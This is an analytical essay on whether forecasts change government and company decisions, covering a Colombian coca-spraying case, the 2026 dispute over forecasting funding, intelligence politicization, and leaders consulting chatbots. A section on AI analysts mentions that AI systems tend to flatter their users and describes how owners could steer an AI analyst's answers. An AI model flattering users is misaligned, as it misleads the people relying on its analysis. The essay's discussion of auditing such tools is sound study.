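When Ciocca and colleagues asked their American interviewees how likely the US government was to adopt a crowd forecasting platform within five to ten years, the average answer was 74%. The researchers thought the apparent success of Cosmic Bazaar abroad and the coming launch of INFER's platforms had probably made the interviewees optimistic. INFER's successor has since closed, though the five-to-ten-year period has not yet ended.

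### A narcotics bureau with planes to spare

The best-documented case is much smaller. For its 2017 paper *Getting it Righter, Faster*, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, traced a forecast to one office of the US State Department and asked the official who received it what difference it had made.

The Bureau of International Narcotics and Law Enforcement Affairs had helped Colombia destroy coca, the plant used to make cocaine, by spraying it with weedkiller from the air. Colombia suspended the spraying in May 2015, citing fears that the weedkiller caused cancer. Some people suspected that the government really wanted to please the FARC, a rebel group it was negotiating a peace deal with. If so, spraying might resume after the deal.

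This left the bureau with a fleet of modified crop-dusting planes that it might not need again. If the suspension was permanent, it made sense to get rid of the planes and spend heavily on destroying the plants by hand. If it was temporary, the bureau should keep the planes and pay only for short manual programmes, to save money for when spraying resumed. The bureau compromised by auctioning some planes and arranging to give the rest to the Colombian police, but it still had to decide how much to spend on manual work.

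CNAS and the bureau worked with Good Judgment, whose superforecasters estimated the chance that Colombia would allow spraying again before its president's term ended in August 2018. The forecasters gave the bureau a probability, which they kept up to date, and an analysis of what might raise or lower it.

The forecasters thought spraying was unlikely to resume, which the bureau already believed. Richard Glenn, who directed its programmes in the Western Hemisphere, told CNAS that the forecast was useful but had little effect for that reason. If the forecast had shown a high chance of spraying, the bureau, which was free to move the money, would probably have spent less on manual eradication or chosen shorter programmes.

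The forecast therefore changed no decision, but it may still have been worth buying. Suppose ten offices each pay $50,000 for a forecast like this one. Nine learn what they already believed, and the tenth learns in time to avoid wasting $2 million. The forecasts cost $500,000 and save four times as much, yet nine of the ten officials would say, like Glenn, that the forecast made little difference. To judge whether such forecasts are worthwhile, a government would need to know how often they contradict what an office believes and how often they are right when they do, and one case can't show either. CNAS also relied on what Glenn thought the bureau would have done, and its authors had support from Good Judgment.

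Glenn's interview revealed two other obstacles. One was that the bureau had no clear idea how high the probability had to be before it should change course. It could compare the costs of its options fairly easily, but it could not estimate how much each would reduce the supply of cocaine or how Congress would react. Without those estimates, it could not calculate a break-even point like the one for the company head deciding whether to release a model.

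The other obstacle was a lack of planning staff. The State Department's planners work centrally on broad strategy, and CNAS found that this gave little help to an office that must decide "what to do with a fleet of armored crop dusters". CNAS recommended giving such offices their own people to ask forecasting questions and use the answers. An AI tool could do part of that job at very little cost, which counts in the proposal's favour.

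CNAS is less convincing when it argues that forecasts could have saved lives in Iraq. The danger roadside bombs posed to army vehicles was clear as early as 2003, but the Pentagon did not make armoured replacements a priority until 2007. It then sent more than 10,000 within a year. Forecasts of a steep rise in bombings might have brought the switch forward, as CNAS suggests, but the Pentagon had four years of growing casualties to learn from, so it isn't obvious that missing information caused the delay.

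### Czech ministries and company markets

Forecasters in FORPOL, a Czech project that organised forecasting for ministries, cared about who would use their predictions and for what purpose. But the organisers could not detect much difference in turnout or accuracy between more and less useful questions, apart from a few badly chosen ones. After interviewing the best forecasters, one organiser concluded that usefulness worked more like a switch than a sliding scale. It seemed to matter whether forecasters trusted the project to ask worthwhile questions and pass on feedback from the institutions. These findings about forecasters' motives could help a ministry recruit a crowd, but they don't show whether the forecasts changed ministries' decisions.

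Forecasts may change decisions more easily in companies, because managers can act without passing a law and can see the effect on profits. Google has run prediction markets in which employees traded on questions such as whether a product would launch on time and how many people would use it. Ford ran markets on its weekly car sales. The economists Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz studied the markets at Google, Ford and a third company, and found that the markets' forecasts had a mean squared error up to 25% lower than those of the companies' own experts. If the experts' sales forecasts were typically off by 10%, a 25% reduction would mean the markets' forecasts were typically off by about 8.7%.

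That improvement is useful to a company planning how many cars to build. But Cowgill and Zitzewitz measured accuracy, not what managers did with the prices, and they noted that businesses had been slow to use such markets to make decisions. Google's markets also tended to be too optimistic about outcomes that were good for Google, so managers who relied on them would have needed to correct for that.

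The difficulty may be partly in the design of prediction markets. Sempere (2026), in *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme*, argues that they struggle to connect to real decisions and so may be tempted to become casinos. Early enthusiasts hoped for markets that would tell a board whether to fire its chief executive, but Sempere sees little of that spirit on Kalshi, one of the largest prediction markets today. Sempere contrasts them with financial markets, where an investor who thinks that a founder will succeed can buy a stake in the business. The investment rewards a correct prediction and also helps to bring it about. (This is mostly true of new companies that are raising money, since ordinary share trading just passes shares from one investor to another.)

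Others put more of the blame on forecasters' choice of questions. *Why forecasting fails decision makers*, by a former British Treasury adviser who now runs the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, argues that forecasters perfect the wording of a question and neglect whether it is the right one. Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* (2026) reports a similar point from Ezra Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director. He told a conference in June 2026 that researchers often start from the academic literature when they should start from "questions that policymakers actually care about". The Colombian case suggests that asking the right question is necessary but not sufficient, since the forecasters there agreed the question with the office that needed the answer and the answer still changed nothing.

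### The dispute of 2026

In 2026 Marcus Abramovitch urged donors in the effective altruism movement, who try to give where their money will do the most good, to stop funding forecasting. He had himself been the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, for about a year, and had made tens of thousands of dollars on real-money markets.

Abramovitch estimated that the movement had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. Other charities with similar donors can point to hens that no longer live in cages or lives saved by malaria nets, but he could find hardly any cases in which a forecast had led to a demonstrably better decision about something important. He also found it suspicious that much of the money had gone into platforms and tools. If forecasts were valuable, he argued, funders would mostly be paying for answers to important questions. He thought forecasting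 remained popular because it is an enjoyable game, and someone who moves a market from 57% to 53% can easily believe they have done something useful.

Josh Rosenberg, the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, replied that much of the evidence was confidential. He acknowledged an interest in the outcome, shared many of Abramovitch's concerns, and said that forecasting had so far achieved much less than he had hoped. But he said the institute had influenced several important decisions. The table shows how much of this outsiders can check.

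| What the institute says it influenced | What it has made public | What outsiders still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies' scaling policies, their own rules on which safeguards more capable models need | The work mostly assessed biological and cyber risks, and safeguards against them | Which companies took part, and what they changed |
| Senior US national security officials | It advised some officials, and its tests of AI forecasters interested others | Whether anyone decided differently |
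| Research at American and British government agencies | It has given presentations to several, including the Congressional Budget Office | How the agencies used the research |
| A funder's call for better AI benchmarks | The call cites one of its tournaments, and the institute was told that the tournament played a part | Whether the funder would have issued the call anyway |

The last case is the only one that outsiders can trace from a forecast to a decision. In the institute's 2022 tournament, forecasters predicted that AI would reach the top scores within a few years on most existing benchmarks, which are standard tests of what AI models can do. The tournament also showed that progress on those benchmarks would do little to settle disagreements about AI's effects. If two people disagree about whether AI will cause a catastrophe but expect the same test scores, they can't use the scores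 to tell who is right. Both findings were good reasons to fund harder and more informative tests, and Coefficient Giving, a funder then called Open Philanthropy, invited proposals for them.

This is a real but modest example. By Rosenberg's account, the tournament was only part of the inspiration for the call. The decision was made by a charitable funder that already took forecasting seriously and had supported the institute, not by a sceptical minister or a company with profits at stake. The tournament's participants also badly underestimated how soon AI would reach several milestones, as described earlier. They still helped the funder, mainly by showing which tests would soon be useless, and that did not require precise probabilities.

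Rosenberg also argued more broadly that it is unfair to compare forecasting with malaria nets, because the institute, like a think tank or a statistics website, produces information that many people use in small ways, and its effects are hard to trace. This is a reasonable argument about how to judge research, but people could also use it to defend research that achieves nothing. Newspapers and major reports on AI safety cite the institute's work, and it sets itself targets for prominent citations, but someone can cite a forecast to support a decision they have already made.

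Abramovitch answered that people whose jobs depend on forecasting should expect to overrate it. That doesn't show that Rosenberg is wrong, but it is a good reason to want confirmation from someone else. Financial dependence can also keep critics quiet. In April 2026 Sempere reported feeling freer to discuss the funder's forecasting grants because a grant connected with the newsletter would not be renewed. Many of the people who know the field best depend on the same few funders, so the field's public reputation may be somewhat better than its private one.

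Other critics asked whether the influence was for the better. One objected that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had thought AI very unlikely to cause human extinction (their median estimate was about 0.4% by 2100). If the danger is far greater, advice based on that view could make a company's safety rules worse. The same critic thought the companies' policies were weak anyway, and that the companies ignored them when profits were at stake. Rosenberg replied that the institute's advice had mainly concerned biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and specialists largely agree.

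That answers the narrow objection about extinction, but two groups can agree and both be wrong. If a company's forecasters expect a dangerous capability in three years and it arrives in one, the company may not have its safeguards ready. Forecasters have repeatedly expected AI advances later than they came. In other cases, better forecasts could have saved a company from wasting effort on an exaggerated risk. Nobody can tell which happened more often without knowing what the companies changed.

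Another reader observed that Rosenberg's defence depended almost entirely on the examples about AI. Rosenberg largely accepted this. Most of the institute's money goes to work on AI, and he agreed that funders should compare this work with other ways of making AI safer. That is a harder test than showing that forecasts are useful at all. A grant that slightly improves a company's safety rules would have to do more good than spending the same money on, for example, technical research into controlling AI systems.

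### Why did Coefficient Giving close its fund?

Coefficient Giving made its Forecasting Fund inactive on 30 March 2026. It still makes what it calls key forecasting grants through other funds, including its fund for work on advanced AI. It did not explain the decision in the closing notice or in its announcement five weeks earlier. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), published between the two, does not mention the Forecasting Fund.

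A shortage of money is probably not the reason. According to the letter, Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion in 2025 and was giving nearly every fund a larger budget for 2026. The Forecasting Fund granted about $15.9 million in 2025, less than 2% of the total.

One possible clue is that the letter says new AI models were reaching benchmarks much faster than most superforecasters or specialists had predicted, and that specialists had predicted the pace of progress more accurately than superforecasters. A funder that believed this might reasonably lose some enthusiasm for superforecasters' views on AI. But the letter does not connect this point to the fund, and a simpler explanation fits the facts equally well. If the most valuable forecasting projects are now about AI, the staff who fund other AI work may be the best people to compare them with the alternatives.

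The closure is therefore poor evidence that Coefficient Giving had decided forecasting does not work. Forecasting projects may now have to compete directly with other projects, as several people in the dispute wanted. Abramovitch welcomed the change but doubted that the funder would spend less than $5 million on forecasting in either 2026 or 2027. EA Funds, a smaller grant-maker, also includes forecasting among the fields that its new Transformative AI Fund will support.

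### What would count as evidence?

The easiest way to find out whether forecasts change decisions is to ask officials afterwards. The Federation of American Scientists memo on crowd forecasting proposed reviews of this kind, which would be better than nothing, but people remember their earlier opinions badly. At the conference in June, Philip Tetlock warned of hindsight bias, the tendency to believe after an event that one had expected it. An official who has read a forecast may believe they learned nothing new from it, or may credit it for a choice they would have made anyway.

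A written record made at the time would avoid much of this problem. Each entry would need four things:

- what the official plans to do, written before they see the forecast
- how high or low the probability would have to be to change that plan
- the forecast itself
- what the official finally does, and why

In the Colombian case, the bureau might have written that it planned to pay for three years of manual eradication but would switch to one-year contracts if the chance of renewed spraying was above 40%. A later reader could then have seen that a forecast of 60% would change the plan and one of 10% would not. Writing down the 40% would also have made the bureau think about its break-even point, which might have been as useful as the forecast.

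The first entry matters most because it records what would have happened otherwise. Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official, told the same conference that disaster managers should measure success by the harm they avoid. If 4,000 people die when 100,000 might have, the managers have done well. But the 100,000 can only be estimated, and the estimate is more believable if it was made before the disaster. Similarly, if an AI company says that forecasts improved its safety rules, outsiders need to know which rules it would otherwise have adopted.

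Even a good record can't show that a forecast caused a change, because officials also change their plans when they read the news or talk to colleagues. A randomised trial could isolate the forecast's effect. If officials abandoned 10% of their plans without a forecast and 20% with one, a trial would need about 400 decisions, half of them with a forecast, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In the 2026 dispute, a researcher from the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of research results, knew of no randomised trial on the question but was working on one.

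Four hundred decisions would have been far too many for a team of superforecasters who needed weeks for each answer. With an AI tool, a large government department could reach that number within a year or two, using routine choices about budgets, inspections and staffing. The tool could prompt officials to enter their plans before it displayed a probability, and save both automatically. Officials might resist because the record would also show when they had ignored a good forecast, and some would enter a vague plan just to see the probability. A trial would also need to check how the decisions turned out, because forecasts could change many plans for the worse.

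Decisions about AI companies' scaling policies are too rare and too different from one another for a trial, so the best available evidence would be an independent review of the confidential cases. The institute already shares case studies with its funders, who assess their value. The funders have good reason to avoid wasting money, but they chose the grants, so they are not fully independent. A reviewer with no stake in the result could sign a confidentiality agreement, read the drafts from before and after the advice, and interview the people who made the decision.

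The reviewer would need to choose the cases or see all of them. If an institute has advised 30 organisations and describes only the three that went best, readers can't tell whether it succeeds usually or one time in ten. The reviewer could publish how many of the 30 changed a decision, how many of those changes looked sensible, and how many organisations did nothing, without naming any company or official.

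## What happens to analysis that leaders do not want to hear?

Forecasts often fail to change leaders' minds. An official who dislikes a forecast may ignore it, send it back for revision or replace the people who produced it. Intelligence agencies have the longest record of when and why this happens, because their analysts have spent decades giving presidents and prime ministers unwelcome news.

### How close should analysts be to the people they advise?

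People usually remember Sherman Kent, who led the US government's Office of National Estimates from 1953 to 1967, for wanting analysts to keep their distance from policymakers. He wanted analysts to be free to reach conclusions that policymakers would dislike. The worry was that analysts who work with ministers every day come to share their hopes. A former chair of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee has warned of a "magic circle" of senior policymakers, in which the excitement of a crisis makes objectivity impossible.

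Robert Gates argued the opposite as director of the CIA, telling staff in 1992 that their work would become irrelevant if they ignored what policymakers cared about. Rovner (2008), in *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization*, points out that Gates and Kent disagreed less than their reputations suggest. Kent also believed that intelligence existed to guide action, and thought it was more dangerous for analysts to be too far from policymakers than too close.

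The political scientist Richard Betts has argued that some engagement between analysts and policymakers is healthy, because even analysts who correctly spot the signs of an attack have to persuade someone to act, and they can't do that from a distance. He also thinks agencies can sometimes bring political biases into the open and let them compete, instead of pretending that nobody has any. Commenting later on Rovner's *Fixing the Facts*, he wrote that intelligence should "inform policymakers without pandering to them", and that doing both is surprisingly hard, though doing either is easy.

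Healthy questioning of an analysis can look the same as pressure to change it. In the 1980s, when Gates was a deputy director of the CIA, he edited analysts' drafts closely and sent many back. His supporters said he was correcting sloppy arguments, while some analysts believed he would pass on only the estimates that made the Soviet Union look threatening. A minister who asks why a tool puts the chance of a cyberattack at 8% is doing a good job, but an analyst who knows which answer the minister prefers may hear the question as a request for a different number.

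Lamanna (2011) compared the United States with Britain, where analysts and policymakers work much more closely together. Lamanna suggests that American leaders have stronger incentives to politicize intelligence, partly because their government is less secretive and less centralized, and that this led the United States to keep analysts further from policymakers. If so, copying the British arrangement in Washington could be risky.

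### Why leaders want more certainty than analysts can give

Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, argued in 2010 that leaders and intelligence agencies clash under presidents of every kind because their jobs make different demands. Leaders have to act confidently in an ambiguous world. They also have to sell their policies, and they need the agencies' backing because the public trusts the agencies' judgement, according to *The Limits of Intelligence*, The Wilson Quarterly's summary of Jervis's article. When a president presses analysts for that backing, their analysis is likely to get worse.

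Careful analysts attach conditions to almost everything they write, because foreign governments hide their plans and may change them. But a minister trying to get a testing law through parliament would rather say that the law will stop cyberattacks than that it will probably cut the chance of a major one from 8% to 3%. This difference helps to explain why many of the American insiders interviewed about crowd forecasting complained that policymakers had little interest in probabilities.

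*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) notes that many scholars believe leaders who exaggerate their chances of success are more likely to start disastrous wars. Such leaders may therefore be the least willing to listen to an analyst's doubts, even though they most need to hear them.

### Three ways the relationship fails

Rovner treats some friction as normal and describes three more serious failures. The first is neglect, in which leaders ignore intelligence or pick out the parts that support their views. President Nixon thought the CIA was full of liberals who wanted to sabotage his foreign policy. He stopped reading his daily intelligence summary and relied on his adviser Henry Kissinger.

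The opposite problem is excessive harmony, in which leaders trust their analysts too much. Before the 1973 war, Israel's leaders greatly trusted their military intelligence service, which had a well-placed source in Egypt. The service believed that Egypt would not attack until it had bombers and missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Front-line commanders began issuing warnings on 24 September, but Israel took no steps towards mobilising until 5 October, the day before both countries attacked. A forecasting tool with an excellent record could produce the same complacency, especially if the world changed in ways its past questions had not tested.

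The third failure is politicization, which Rovner defines as manipulating intelligence so that it reflects what policymakers want. Leaders can do this directly, by demanding particular conclusions, rewarding analysts who comply or appointing people who already agree with them, or indirectly, by hinting at the answer they want. Paul O'Neill, a former US Treasury secretary, said that a leader can guarantee one-sided information without pressuring anyone, just by telling staff that a decision has been made and needs justifying.

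Analysts can also censor themselves. In *The Danger of Politicized Intelligence after a Nuclear Deal*, Rovner warns of "soft politicization", in which intelligence officials tone down bad news to keep their access to policymakers. Nobody has to pressure them, so an investigator would find no evidence of pressure.

### When do leaders apply pressure?

Leaders can ignore intelligence, and anyone caught interfering with it risks a scandal, so Rovner asks why they would ever bother to change it. His answer, which he calls the oversell model, is that leaders sometimes need intelligence to persuade other people. Secret information is unusually persuasive because the public can't check it and tends to assume that the agencies know more than they can reveal. An estimate full of doubts is useless for this purpose, and open disagreement from an agency weakens the leader's case.

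The model has two conditions, and politicization requires both:

- The leader has made a public commitment and would look weak by abandoning it.
- The policy faces a "critical constituency", meaning a domestic group that could wreck the policy or the leader's career. It could be voters, the legislature, the leader's own party or a campaign devoted to a single issue.

Leaders are likely to pressure analysts most directly when they are firmly committed to a policy and face dangerous opposition. If either the commitment or the opposition is weak, they are more likely to hint at what they want or to leave the analysts alone.

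Other explanations concern the agencies. Leaders might pressure analysts who work near them, or agencies that depend on them for money and protection. Rovner compared these explanations with his own in three pairs of cases, including the two below.

| Case | Public commitment | Domestic opposition | What leaders did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam, 1964 | Avoided | None that mattered yet | Ignored the estimates |
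| Vietnam, 1967 | Firm | Public, Congress, antiwar movement | Made the CIA accept a lower enemy count |
| Iraq, United States, 2002–2003 | Fairly firm by mid-2002 | Weak at first, then growing | Pressed for more certain estimates |
| Iraq, Britain, 2002–2003 | Not firm until shortly before the war | Strong throughout | Pressed for more certain estimates |

### Vietnam: the same president, two responses

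In 1964 the Office of National Estimates produced two estimates that challenged the "domino theory", the idea that if South Vietnam became communist, its neighbours would follow. The theory was a main reason for American involvement, so the estimates should have been alarming. They circulated widely in the White House, but hardly anyone reacted. Officials kept using the domino theory in public and did not ask the analysts to explain or change their reasoning.

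President Johnson had carefully avoided a firm commitment in Vietnam at that point, and no powerful group opposed what he was doing, so he could ignore the estimates without harming himself politically.

Three years later, the CIA and the military disagreed about the size of the enemy's forces. By then, Johnson had committed to a strategy of wearing those forces down. CIA analysts believed the enemy was much larger and more resilient than the military's figures implied. If they were right, the strategy seemed likely to fail. The data were ambiguous, and both sides had plausible rules about whom to count. Much of the argument was about part-time village militias. But the White House would not accept a compromise, and pressured the CIA until it endorsed the military's lower number.

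Both cases involved the same president and the same war. But by the later case, Johnson needed support from the public and Congress for an increasingly bloody conflict, and a growing antiwar movement would have welcomed the CIA's figures.

However, the CIA's director had also changed. John McCone had a cold relationship with Johnson in 1964, while Richard Helms had earned the president's respect by 1967 and regularly joined his most important discussions. Johnson may have pressed the CIA because he was now close to its director. Rovner acknowledges that this also explains the general pattern, but argues that domestic politics better explains the timing and form of the pressure.

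The Vietnam cases are discouraging for anyone who hopes to help leaders by giving them forecasts early. In principle, early is the best time, because a leader who has made no promises can still change course easily. But Johnson's officials also found it easy to do nothing in 1964, and by the time the numbers mattered to them, they wanted the numbers changed.

### Iraq: two governments, one mistake

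After the September 2001 terrorist attacks, President Bush faced little domestic resistance on security, and by mid-2002 his administration was fairly firmly committed to war with Iraq. In the second half of that year, American estimates of Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear weapons became more ominous, although the agencies had little new information. According to Rovner, policymakers encouraged analysts to assume the worst and leave out their doubts. They then pressed intelligence chiefs to publish unclassified versions of their findings and to support the policy in public.

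The British government faced the two conditions in a different order. Opposition to war with Iraq was strong from the start, but ministers did not firmly commit to military action until shortly before the invasion in March 2003. They also wanted the published intelligence to sound certain. Within a year of the invasion, it was clear that Iraq had no stockpile of weapons of mass destruction.

Rovner considers the American and British cases a hard test of the oversell model, because its two conditions were only moderately strong overall in each country. The cases also test the rival explanations. If closeness to policymakers caused politicization, it should have been much worse in Britain. If dependence caused it, American agencies should have been the ones to give way, because they needed protection from critics who blamed them for failing to prevent the 2001 attacks. Leaders applied pressure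 in both countries, as the oversell model predicts.

It is less certain that political pressure caused the mistaken estimates of Iraq's weapons. United Nations inspectors had left Iraq in 1998, so analysts were largely guessing from Saddam Hussein's past behaviour, which gave them reasons other than pressure to suspect the worst. President Bush's own commission on the failure reported in 2005 that it had found no evidence of political pressure changing analysts' judgements about the weapons, though it thought the environment they worked in discouraged doubt. Rovner (2012) nevertheless blamed the estimates on a complete collapse in relations between intelligence officials and policymakers. Indirect pressure leaves few traces, so the commission could have missed it, and Rovner's claim is harder to disprove.

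The model rests on only six cases. Rovner chose them to include nearly all the major American episodes of politicization over four decades, so they show what those episodes had in common better than they show how often committed, embattled leaders leave their analysts alone. The 1964 case is the main exception. The model is therefore a good guide to when to worry, but it doesn't give the probability that a leader will interfere.

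Interference also does damage outside the leader's office, because other people still trust the analysis. The forecaster in the earlier example gave 170 warnings and 830 all-clears in 1,000 decisions about releasing an AI model, and harm would follow only 2.4% of the all-clears. If the company's managers secretly turn half of the warnings into all-clears, there will be 915 all-clears, and harm would follow 60 of them, or 6.6%. A regulator that would block any release with more than a 5% chance of harm, and that still believes the 2.4% figure, will approve releases it should have blocked.

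### The dismissals of 2025

Partly because of Iraq, the 2004 law that created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) also set standards for honest analysis and provided for an official to hear complaints about bias. The National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint assessments, became part of ODNI. In 2025, the Council's leaders lost their jobs after a dispute that closely resembles Rovner's cases.

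President Trump had invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a 1798 law, to deport alleged members of the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua without the usual legal process, on the grounds that Venezuela's government directed the gang. The National Intelligence Council concluded that the government most likely did not. *Gradually, and Then Suddenly* (Curlee and Feinberg, 2026) reports that Joe Kent, chief of staff to intelligence director Tulsi Gabbard, pressed the Council's acting chair, Mike Collins, to "rethink" the assessment, and that Collins refused. Gabbard dismissed Collins and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof, in May 2025, weeks after the assessment (Defense One, *US spy chief fires intelligence leaders who disputed Trump's Venezuela-gang claims*, 2025).

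Gabbard's office said instead that the two had opposed Trump, and that Gabbard was ending the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence. WOKV reported that the office gave no examples, and that the two each had more than 25 years' experience in intelligence.

Each side was therefore accusing the other of politicization. Rovner's framework allows for this, since analysts can also slant or leak their findings to undermine a policy they dislike. He describes a cycle in which leaders who fear sabotage look for friendlier answers, analysts take this as interference, and each side grows more suspicious. Trump believed that intelligence officials had undermined his first term, so his distrust predated this dispute. The critics' account is still more convincing in this case, because they described a specific request to reconsider a specific finding, while the government made a general accusation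 without evidence.

The case also fits the oversell model. Trump had committed himself publicly, and opponents were fighting the deportations in court. Rovner did not list judges among his groups, but they could damage the policy. An official assessment that contradicted the policy's legal basis therefore gave its opponents evidence they needed.

In August 2025, Gabbard also abolished the Council's Strategic Futures Group, which every four years wrote *Global Trends*, a report on how the world might change over the next two decades. Her office said the group had pursued a political agenda and that its draft of the next report broke professional standards. The office did not publish the draft when it made these claims, so outsiders could not judge them. The closure was part of a reorganisation that ODNI (2025) presented as a return to its core mission of combining the agencies' intelligence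 and overseeing their work.

Critics replied that the changes formed a pattern. Just Security's *When Intelligence Stops Bounding Uncertainty* observed that the government had removed senior staff, revoked security clearances and tightened ODNI's control over finished intelligence without changing any law. *What They Want to Hear* (Curlee, 2026), by a former CIA analyst who worked on intelligence in Trump's White House until 2025, argued that analysts were learning from the dismissals that only silence would protect their jobs. If this is right, the main effect will be that analysts never write some assessments.

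Long-range analysis is especially easy to attack as biased. A team that has forecast hundreds of short-term events can answer that accusation by publishing its scores, but the Strategic Futures Group could not do that for a report about the 2040s.

### What happened next

The Council shrank further in 2026. Gabbard left in June, and the acting director, Bill Pulte, who had no experience in intelligence, began another round of cuts. By late June about 20 of the Council's staff had gone, including several senior officers responsible for analysis of Russia, China and Europe, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New acting intel czar Bill Pulte starts trimming staff as Trump urged* (2026). ODNI as a whole had already shrunk under Gabbard, from just over 2,000 employees to about 1,300.

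Not all of this was about unwelcome findings. Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, had long wanted a smaller office and said that most of those leaving were returning to their home agencies. Lillis, Holmes and colleagues report in *Trump's new intelligence chief takes over an office in turmoil* that there was broad agreement in both parties that ODNI had grown too large. They also report that Pulte had not used secret intelligence against the president's opponents, which was what critics had feared most. But an official told them that the Council was "severely understaffed" and that people were living in fear of the next cuts.

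Jay Clayton, who took over as director in August, has reversed some of this. *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed* (Palmer, 2026) describes an effort to return the office to its traditional work. That effort included cancelling a plan to build a private dining room in the office of the official in charge of the president's daily briefing. By November, Clayton was asking some of the removed staff to come back, according to Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026).

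These events matter for the proposal because most of the insiders interviewed in 2021 and 2022 wanted to put a new forecasting platform in either ODNI or the Council. Both now have fewer people to run one, and their staff have seen what can happen to people who give unwelcome answers.

Clayton also took charge of AI policy at the White House in October, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*. The intelligence agencies' forecasts about AI could now reach the person responsible for AI policy quickly. But he also oversees the analysts, and he would have to accept a forecast that his policy was failing. Rovner warns that intelligence officials lose their objectivity once they have a stake in a policy's success.

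### Would an AI analyst resist pressure better?

An AI analyst has no mortgage, no hope of promotion and no wish to join the magic circle, so the threats and rewards that work on people would not work on it in the same way. It could also give the president and the most junior official the same probability. (AI systems do tend to flatter their users, which weakens this advantage.)

Whoever controls an AI system has easier ways to avoid unwelcome analysis. Gabbard had to dismiss two experienced officials, which the press reported, but the owner of an AI analyst could get a similar result by changing a paragraph of instructions.

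| Method | With human analysts | With an AI analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Threaten careers | Often effective | Works only on the staff who run the system |
| Appoint someone agreeable | Slow, and colleagues notice | Switch models or edit the instructions in minutes |
| Send the work back | Analysts remember and may complain | Ask again and delete the earlier answers |
| Limit the evidence | Other analysts may have seen it | Remove documents from the system's search |
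| Narrow the question | An analyst can object | The system may simply answer it |

Asking again is a particularly effective way to get a welcome answer. Suppose an official tries ten combinations of models and wordings, each with an independent 20% chance of producing the answer the official wants. The chance of getting that answer at least once is 89%. In practice the answers would be correlated, which would lower the chance, but the official could also try more than ten combinations. The public would then hear that analysis from an advanced AI system supported the policy.

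Human staff are also an important safeguard because they can tell others about political pressure. To detect politicization, Rovner looks for documents that record pressure, complaints from several sources, sudden changes of method, and estimates that hide uncertainty. Most of what the public knows about the 2025 dispute came from officials who objected or were removed. An AI analyst would not resign in protest or call a journalist, and if it replaced most of the staff, few people would be left to notice that its instructions had changed.

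On the other hand, investigators can test an AI analyst in ways that would be impossible with a person like Collins, who could not be made to forget what the White House wanted and then give a second assessment. They can ask a saved copy the same question twice, once with no mention of politics and once after telling it what the minister has promised. If it puts the chance of an attack at 8% the first time and 3% the second, the promise has changed the forecast.

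Such tests require someone outside the leader's control to keep the saved copy and a record of every question, document and answer. Curlee and Feinberg complain that ODNI's official for bias complaints answers to the same leadership that would apply the pressure, and an AI system's auditor could easily be in the same position. Additional tools with different owners would also help, because a minister could quietly replace one system but would find it harder to explain why the others disagreed.

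These precautions will matter more if the tools succeed. Jervis's argument implies that leaders want the agencies' support because the public trusts the agencies. There is little reason to corrupt a little-known forecasting tool. But if voters and legislators regarded a tool as accurate and impartial, its forecasts would carry a lot of weight in a fight over AI regulation, and the government or company that controlled it would have a strong reason to influence its answers. A minister who consults the tool privately has much less reason to interfere, because there is no audience to persuade, but a private forecast is also easy to ignore, as the 1964 estimates were.

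## What happens when leaders take advice from AI?

Some heads of government and ministers already consult AI, though they mostly use ordinary chatbots, not the forecasting tools that proponents have in mind. The public evidence comes from interviews, released records and political rows, so it shows more about what leaders asked than about what they did with the answers.

### Leaders who say they use chatbots

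In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told a newspaper that he often used ChatGPT and a French chatbot, LeChat, for a "second opinion". *Sweden's prime minister uses ChatGPT. How else are governments using chatbots?* (Min, 2025) reports that he asked what others had done, and whether his government should think the complete opposite. Critics replied that Swedes had not voted for ChatGPT. His press secretary described the chatbots as a sounding board and said that no security-sensitive information went into them. Kristersson was using the chatbots for advice on decisions, though nobody has identified a decision that the advice changed.

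Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, used ChatGPT more like a research assistant. Records that *New Scientist* obtained in 2025 under freedom of information law show that he asked why small and medium-sized businesses were slow to adopt AI and received a ten-point list of barriers (Villegas, 2025, *Technology secretary turns to AI for advice, FOI reveals*). He also asked for definitions of terms such as "quantum" and for podcasts that would help him reach a wide audience, according to The Independent's *Tech secretary asks ChatGPT for policy advice*. The first question was about a policy problem within his job, but he didn't ask the chatbot to choose between options in any of these requests.

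American politicians have revealed less. President Trump told reporters in September 2026 that he used AI but did not want to say how (Han, 2026, *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*). Senator Tommy Tuberville has said that he gets background on issues such as Medicare from ChatGPT on long drives. Another case involved drafting, when text generated by Anthropic's Claude ended up by mistake in a summary of an amendment to a defence bill.

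In the latest British case, Downing Street said in November 2026 that an aide had asked ChatGPT for feedback on a draft speech for the prime minister, and that nobody had used the suggestions (EconoTimes' *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft*).

Even less is known about the heads of AI companies. Freedom of information laws generally don't cover private firms, so outsiders depend on what executives choose to disclose.

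### "I asked Gemini"

In South Korea, President Lee Jae Myung wanted the heads of two new agencies, one for serious crimes and one for prosecutions, to attend cabinet meetings. Critics said this would compromise agencies that might have to investigate the president or his ministers. On 21 October 2026, the day after the serious crimes chief attended a meeting, Lee posted an answer from Google's chatbot under the heading "I asked Gemini" (Yi, 2026, *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics*).

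His opponents then asked Gemini questions of their own, and so did a newspaper, the *Chosun Ilbo*.

| Who asked | What they asked about | Gemini's answer |
|---|---|---|
| President Lee | Whether the agency heads may attend | Excluding them contradicts the law, which puts them under the president's authority |
| Kim Jae-won, opposition politician | Whether attendance could undermine confidence in the agencies' neutrality | It could make them look less independent |
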